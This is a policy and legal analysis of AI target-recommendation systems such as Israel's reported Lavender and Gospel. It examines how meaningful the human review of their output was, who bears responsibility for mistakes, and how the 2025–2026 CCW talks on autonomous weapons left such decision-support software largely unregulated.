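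One way to apply the warning is to ask whether the army would have attacked different people without the officer. In the illustration above, it would have attacked almost the same people. But Lavender's reviewers were followed by others who made decisions about civilian harm and the strike itself, and the warning applies in full only if those decisions were nominal too. There is much less public evidence about these later steps.

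An army could test its human check during an exercise by adding people it knows to be civilians to the lists of recommended targets and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject almost none, the check does not work.

### Whether the law requires judgement about each target

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems do more than assist. Drawing on reports about the Israeli systems, they say such software now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. This matters for the legal rules of distinction and precautions, which depend on verifying each target.

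Woodcock's argument concerns proportionality, a legal standard that requires someone to weigh the circumstances, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which only requires reading a number. An attack expected to kill five civilians might be lawful if it stops a commander who is about to launch rockets, but unlawful if the target is a junior member asleep at home. Woodcock concludes that software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for that purpose, because producing a statistical output is not the same as weighing values. She is more guarded about software that only supplies information, but says it may distort the commander's reasoning if it is unreliable, biased or opaque.

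According to Abraham's sources, Lavender supplied information about who someone was, so only the more guarded argument applies. The sources also described fixed limits on civilian deaths, which are closer to what Woodcock objects to because they replace a standard with a number. But they said that commanders set those limits, and the IDF denies that authorisation was ever automatic.

Defenders reply that the law requires a reasonable decision on the information available at the time and does not prescribe a method. Eric Jensen, a law-of-war scholar, pointed out in a 2020 discussion of autonomous weapons that states had not agreed on any legal requirement for a human to decide which targets to select and engage. If the law contains no such requirement even for autonomous weapons, it is hard to see why it would forbid software that leaves the decision to an officer. Blanchard and Bruun report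 broad agreement that commanders may rely on automated tools, though not without limit. Even Nadibaidze, who criticises the systems' reported use in Gaza, accepts in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that they are "not inherently unlawful". On this view, a commander could reasonably use a list that is 90% accurate if his analysts would do no better.

This argument is persuasive about the software in general, but much less so about a 20-second check. Further verification is often feasible when an army is waiting for a man to come home, because it has time to find out more about him. The average accuracy of a list also does not show which names are wrong. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers can disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of error is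 enough doubt, but an officer who could easily have reduced that chance has a weak excuse for not trying.

Software could also help commanders obey the law. Blanchard and Bruun cite suggestions that it could improve estimates of civilian harm, such as by mapping critical infrastructure, and the Australian Army Research Centre reports that some military ethicists expect object-recognition tools to reduce unintended civilian casualties. They may well be right about a tool that spots a school next to a target. The benefit depends on how the army uses the time the software saves. Analysts who no longer have to sort through video can spend longer on each target, or their commander can ask for more targets.

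### Who is responsible for a mistake

Suppose the army kills the plumber. Engineers chose the training data, a commander set the score at which a man became a target, and staff checked a sample and declared the list good enough. An officer then approved his name, someone else estimated how many neighbours would die, another commander authorised the strike and a pilot carried it out. Each could say they reasonably relied on the others' work. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem". An opaque model makes the problem worse, because investigators may be unable to establish why the system marked the plumber.

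Humans are still responsible for the decision, as states broadly agree, and a state still answers for what its armed forces do. Individual blame is harder to assign, because the person who approved the name may not have known how often the list was wrong, and someone who did know may never have seen that name.

Large armies had this problem long before they had AI, and software could reduce it. A system can record the score, the data behind it, who approved the target and how long they took, which is more than an investigator usually gets from a conversation between two analysts. But someone has to decide to keep those records and let investigators see them.

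### Whether policy explains the harm in Gaza

People made most of the decisions that critics blame on Lavender. According to the officers, commanders chose to target junior members, strike them at home, accept a certain number of civilian deaths and shorten the checks. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to its rules of engagement, that is, the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. An army with the same rules and no AI could also have killed a great many civilians.

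Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not find or strike everything the law allowed. Software that recommends targets removes some of that limit. In a hypothetical case, a rule that accepts up to five civilian deaths per target allows at most 500 deaths if analysts find 100 targets, and 50,000 if software helps them find 10,000, though each strike might be lawful on its own.

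Policy and software can both be part of the explanation, because the effect of a permissive rule depends on how many targets there are to apply it to. Shereshevsky treats how much difference the software made in Gaza as an open question. In a war between such bitter enemies, an army without these systems might have caused much less destruction, or it might still have struck as widely as its analysts could manage.

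## How existing law and UN talks treat target recommendation

International humanitarian law already binds an officer who approves a house as a target from a machine-generated list. Blanchard and Bruun find that states accept that this law applies to decision-support systems as well as to autonomous weapons. States have discussed for a decade what the law's general duties mean in practice for people who use autonomous weapons, but they have said very little about what those duties mean for people who use target recommendations.

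### Safeguards that apply only to autonomous weapons

According to the ICRC, the CCW experts' draft report of July 2026 prohibited the use of LAWS if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, with four measures to put this into practice. It also required that systems be tested in realistic and variable conditions and be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. All of this applied only to LAWS, as did the clause on automation bias in the December 2025 draft, so an officer working from a machine-made list of targets has to rely on more general rules.

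| Safeguard in the drafts for LAWS | Closest existing rule for a strike from a machine-made list |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | The people who plan and decide on the strike must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Limits on target types, area and duration | They must call off the strike if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one, but their approval has no expiry date |
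| Testing in realistic conditions | States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the software if it counts as a means or method of warfare |
| Measures against automation bias | No rule mentions it, though attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets |

Delegates changed parts of the draft in the last week of talks. The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the adopted report a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a system's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

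What happened to the clause on automation bias is less certain. One delegation defended it during the final session, according to another United Nations transcript, but the clause does not appear in the Chair's summary. Austria's representative complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs.

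Earlier drafts restricted LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, but the July draft no longer did. The ICRC wanted this limit restored, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A militant's house is similar, because only his use of it could make it a military target.

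These two rules would stop an army from using autonomous weapons against the people Lavender reportedly marked or the homes the Gospel reportedly recommended. The army could still use software to recommend the same targets and send piloted aircraft to strike them. Strict rules for LAWS alone might make recommendation software more attractive to armies, though this is speculation.

The phrase "control and human judgement" was a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's representative preferred it to "human judgement and control", which she thought could suggest continuous human control over a system. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both terms. Singapore's representative objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming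 threat. That time limit does not apply to strikes on houses.

Türkiye's representative said on 4 September that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC, which wants much stronger rules, also told the Group that the duty to control a weapon's effects comes from existing law. If they are right, excluding the officer with the list from this part of the text changes little, because the same law already applies. The exclusion matters more for practical measures, such as realistic testing and traceability, which existing law does not spell out.

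### Whether Article 36 reviews cover the software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun consider it less clear whether decision-support software does, and note that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

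The ICRC reportedly holds that decision-support software needs a review if it is part of a weapon platform, which makes it a means of warfare, or if it influences how armed forces use their weapons, which makes it a method of warfare. Software that sends coordinates directly to an armed drone would be covered as a means. A separate list of houses would have to be covered as a method, because it is not part of the aircraft but largely determines where the aircraft drops its bombs.

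The second category is hard to limit because many things influence how armed forces use weapons. A weather forecast can delay an attack, and a map can change its route, but few lawyers would want to review every forecast and map. One possible reply is that a forecast affects how an army attacks a target it has already chosen, while recommendation software affects whom it attacks. This distinction fits Lavender as the intelligence officers described it, with a routine for approving strikes built around its list. It fits less well if Lavender is a database that analysts search for information, as the IDF describes it. Whether Lavender needs a review could therefore depend on which description is accurate.

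Lawyers who reviewed only the code would probably approve it, since even critics accept that these systems are not inherently unlawful. But the officers' most serious complaints were about how the army used the software, including where it set the threshold for marking someone and how little checking it required. A commander can change both without installing anything new, so a useful review would have to cover these choices and happen again when they change. The delegation that defended the clause on automation bias also supported new reviews after substantive modifications to existing systems, but the draft provided for such reviews only for LAWS.

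Even a broad reading of Article 36 would have limited reach. Israel, the United States and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye accepted the report's paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would follow its own obligations. It did not accept that the paragraph reflected settled customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants all the draft's preventive measures to become legal requirements. States also rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders would have little chance to judge whether reviewers had asked the right questions.

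### How decision support stayed at the edge of the Geneva talks

The Group's mandate left little room for decision-support systems. In 2023, states asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025) on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS, without deciding what kind of instrument this would be. In 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group came closest to including recommendation software with the clause on "support" that it dropped from the draft definition in 2024.

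The UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views on military AI, received more direct calls to address decision support. In April 2025, the ICRC, Ingvild Bode and colleagues, and New Zealand campaigners including the local branch of Stop Killer Robots all made submissions. Bode and her colleagues wrote specifically about decision support. Blanchard and Bruun cite all three submissions on the importance of human agency when armed forces use AI, including decision-support systems.

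Delegates in Geneva were mainly concerned with human control over weapons. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella, who monitors the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, connects this refusal with the US military's use of AI for targeting in its war on Iran. Her interpretation is plausible, because a strong standard of human control over weapons would invite questions about how much control people have over machine-made target lists.

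Bangladesh's representative came close to the critics' argument during the final session, when he warned that indirect control must not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". He was speaking of LAWS, but the warning applies equally to an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds.

Opposition to rules for decision support is harder to document than opposition to stronger rules for LAWS. Russia's representative told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for more restrictions on weapons with AI, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. A government that holds this view about weapons that can fire by themselves would probably not accept new rules for software that leaves the decision to an officer.

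Support for a treaty on LAWS grew all the same. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the end of the March session, more than 70 countries supported negotiations. When the Group adopted its report on 4 September, the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on the basic elements.

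Despite the agreement, states seriously disagreed about what the elements were for. Austria wanted them to become the basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the Group's work should not even be a step towards one. The report accommodated both positions by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group should continue.

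### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the conference to start negotiating a new protocol. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October, and presents the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

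That majority could pass a resolution in a General Assembly committee, but in the CCW a single opponent can block a decision. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's report that Russian objections had blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave states the weaker task of drafting an instrument that all of them can accept, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

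An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the same outcome more favourably. Both descriptions are fair. States made progress by moving from listing possible elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the final document could bind nobody.

The seven countries wanted the next stage to build on the September elements. If the experts build on them, they will start from a definition that excludes software separate from a weapon. The experts could agree to add such software, but any state could block the change.

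### Wider talks on military AI

Other forums address military AI, so they can discuss target recommendation without first deciding whether it is a weapon. UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers military AI generally. The Assembly also passes separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, including *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which affirms that humanitarian and human rights law apply to them.

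The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produced a "Blueprint for action" in September 2024. Blanchard and Bruun cite both this document and resolution 79/239 for the principles that military uses of AI must comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for legal decisions. These principles apply to an officer who receives a list of recommended targets, but they do not settle how much checking he must do.

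The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. It applies to military AI beyond weapons and calls for training that helps personnel avoid automation bias, which is closer to what critics of target recommendation want. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind states.

### Three options for decision-support systems

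Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They think each option is defensible, and recommend that states at least consider a separate process.

The case for adding target-recommendation systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons is that both raise questions about human involvement and civilian harm, which diplomats have already spent years discussing. Both would benefit from audit trails, clear chains of command and ways to investigate harmful incidents. Adding these systems would also address Ekelhof's complaint that the debate focuses too narrowly on the weapon. When the debate is about "killer robots", an army can easily answer its critics by pointing to the officer who approved the strike, even if they are asking what the officer actually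 did.

The main practical objection to the Group taking up decision support is that the subject is very broad, including software for scheduling repairs, forecasting conflicts and running war games. If the Group covered all of it, the discussion could become superficial or take far too long. It could limit itself to software that recommends targets, but would then leave out much of what Blanchard and Bruun think an international response should address. The Group has also mostly avoided rules for particular technologies, so it might neglect problems specific to AI, such as how an army collects and uses data.

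A wider scope could also make agreement harder. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules on LAWS, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these patterns hinder the exchange of concessions expected in consensus talks. Adding software that the United States and other NATO members already use would give opponents more to object to. But a narrow scope did not secure a binding mandate in November, so treaty supporters cannot assume that leaving out decision support will secure one.

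Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep a broad definition of autonomous weapons so that an instrument would address the dangers of increasing autonomy. A broad definition would cover more weapons, but software that only recommends targets would still need a separate provision.

A separate process could give more attention to how decision support differs from autonomous weapons. It could address over-reliance on recommendations and the surveillance needed to score a whole population. That surveillance raises questions of human rights law that the LAWS talks have largely left aside.

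A new process would need time, money and experts, and it could produce rules that conflict with those for LAWS. An armed drone connected to recommendation software might fall under one set of rules when an officer must approve each strike and another when a commander turns that requirement off. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that the two processes share expertise to avoid such conflicts. States could also set up a working group on decision support within the existing Group, which would make coordination easier but probably still require consensus.

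States could take no specific approach to decision-support systems and keep discussing military AI in general, expecting the results to influence these systems too. This is flexible and suits governments that want to choose their own forms of human control, but general principles may be too vague to change how a targeting unit works. For example, a commander could sincerely support responsible AI and still judge officers by how many targets they approve.

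States could also act without waiting for these processes. They could apply their own weapons reviews to recommendation software, as Klonowska proposed, and repeat the review when commanders change how they use the software. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it depends on armed forces being willing to restrict their own methods.
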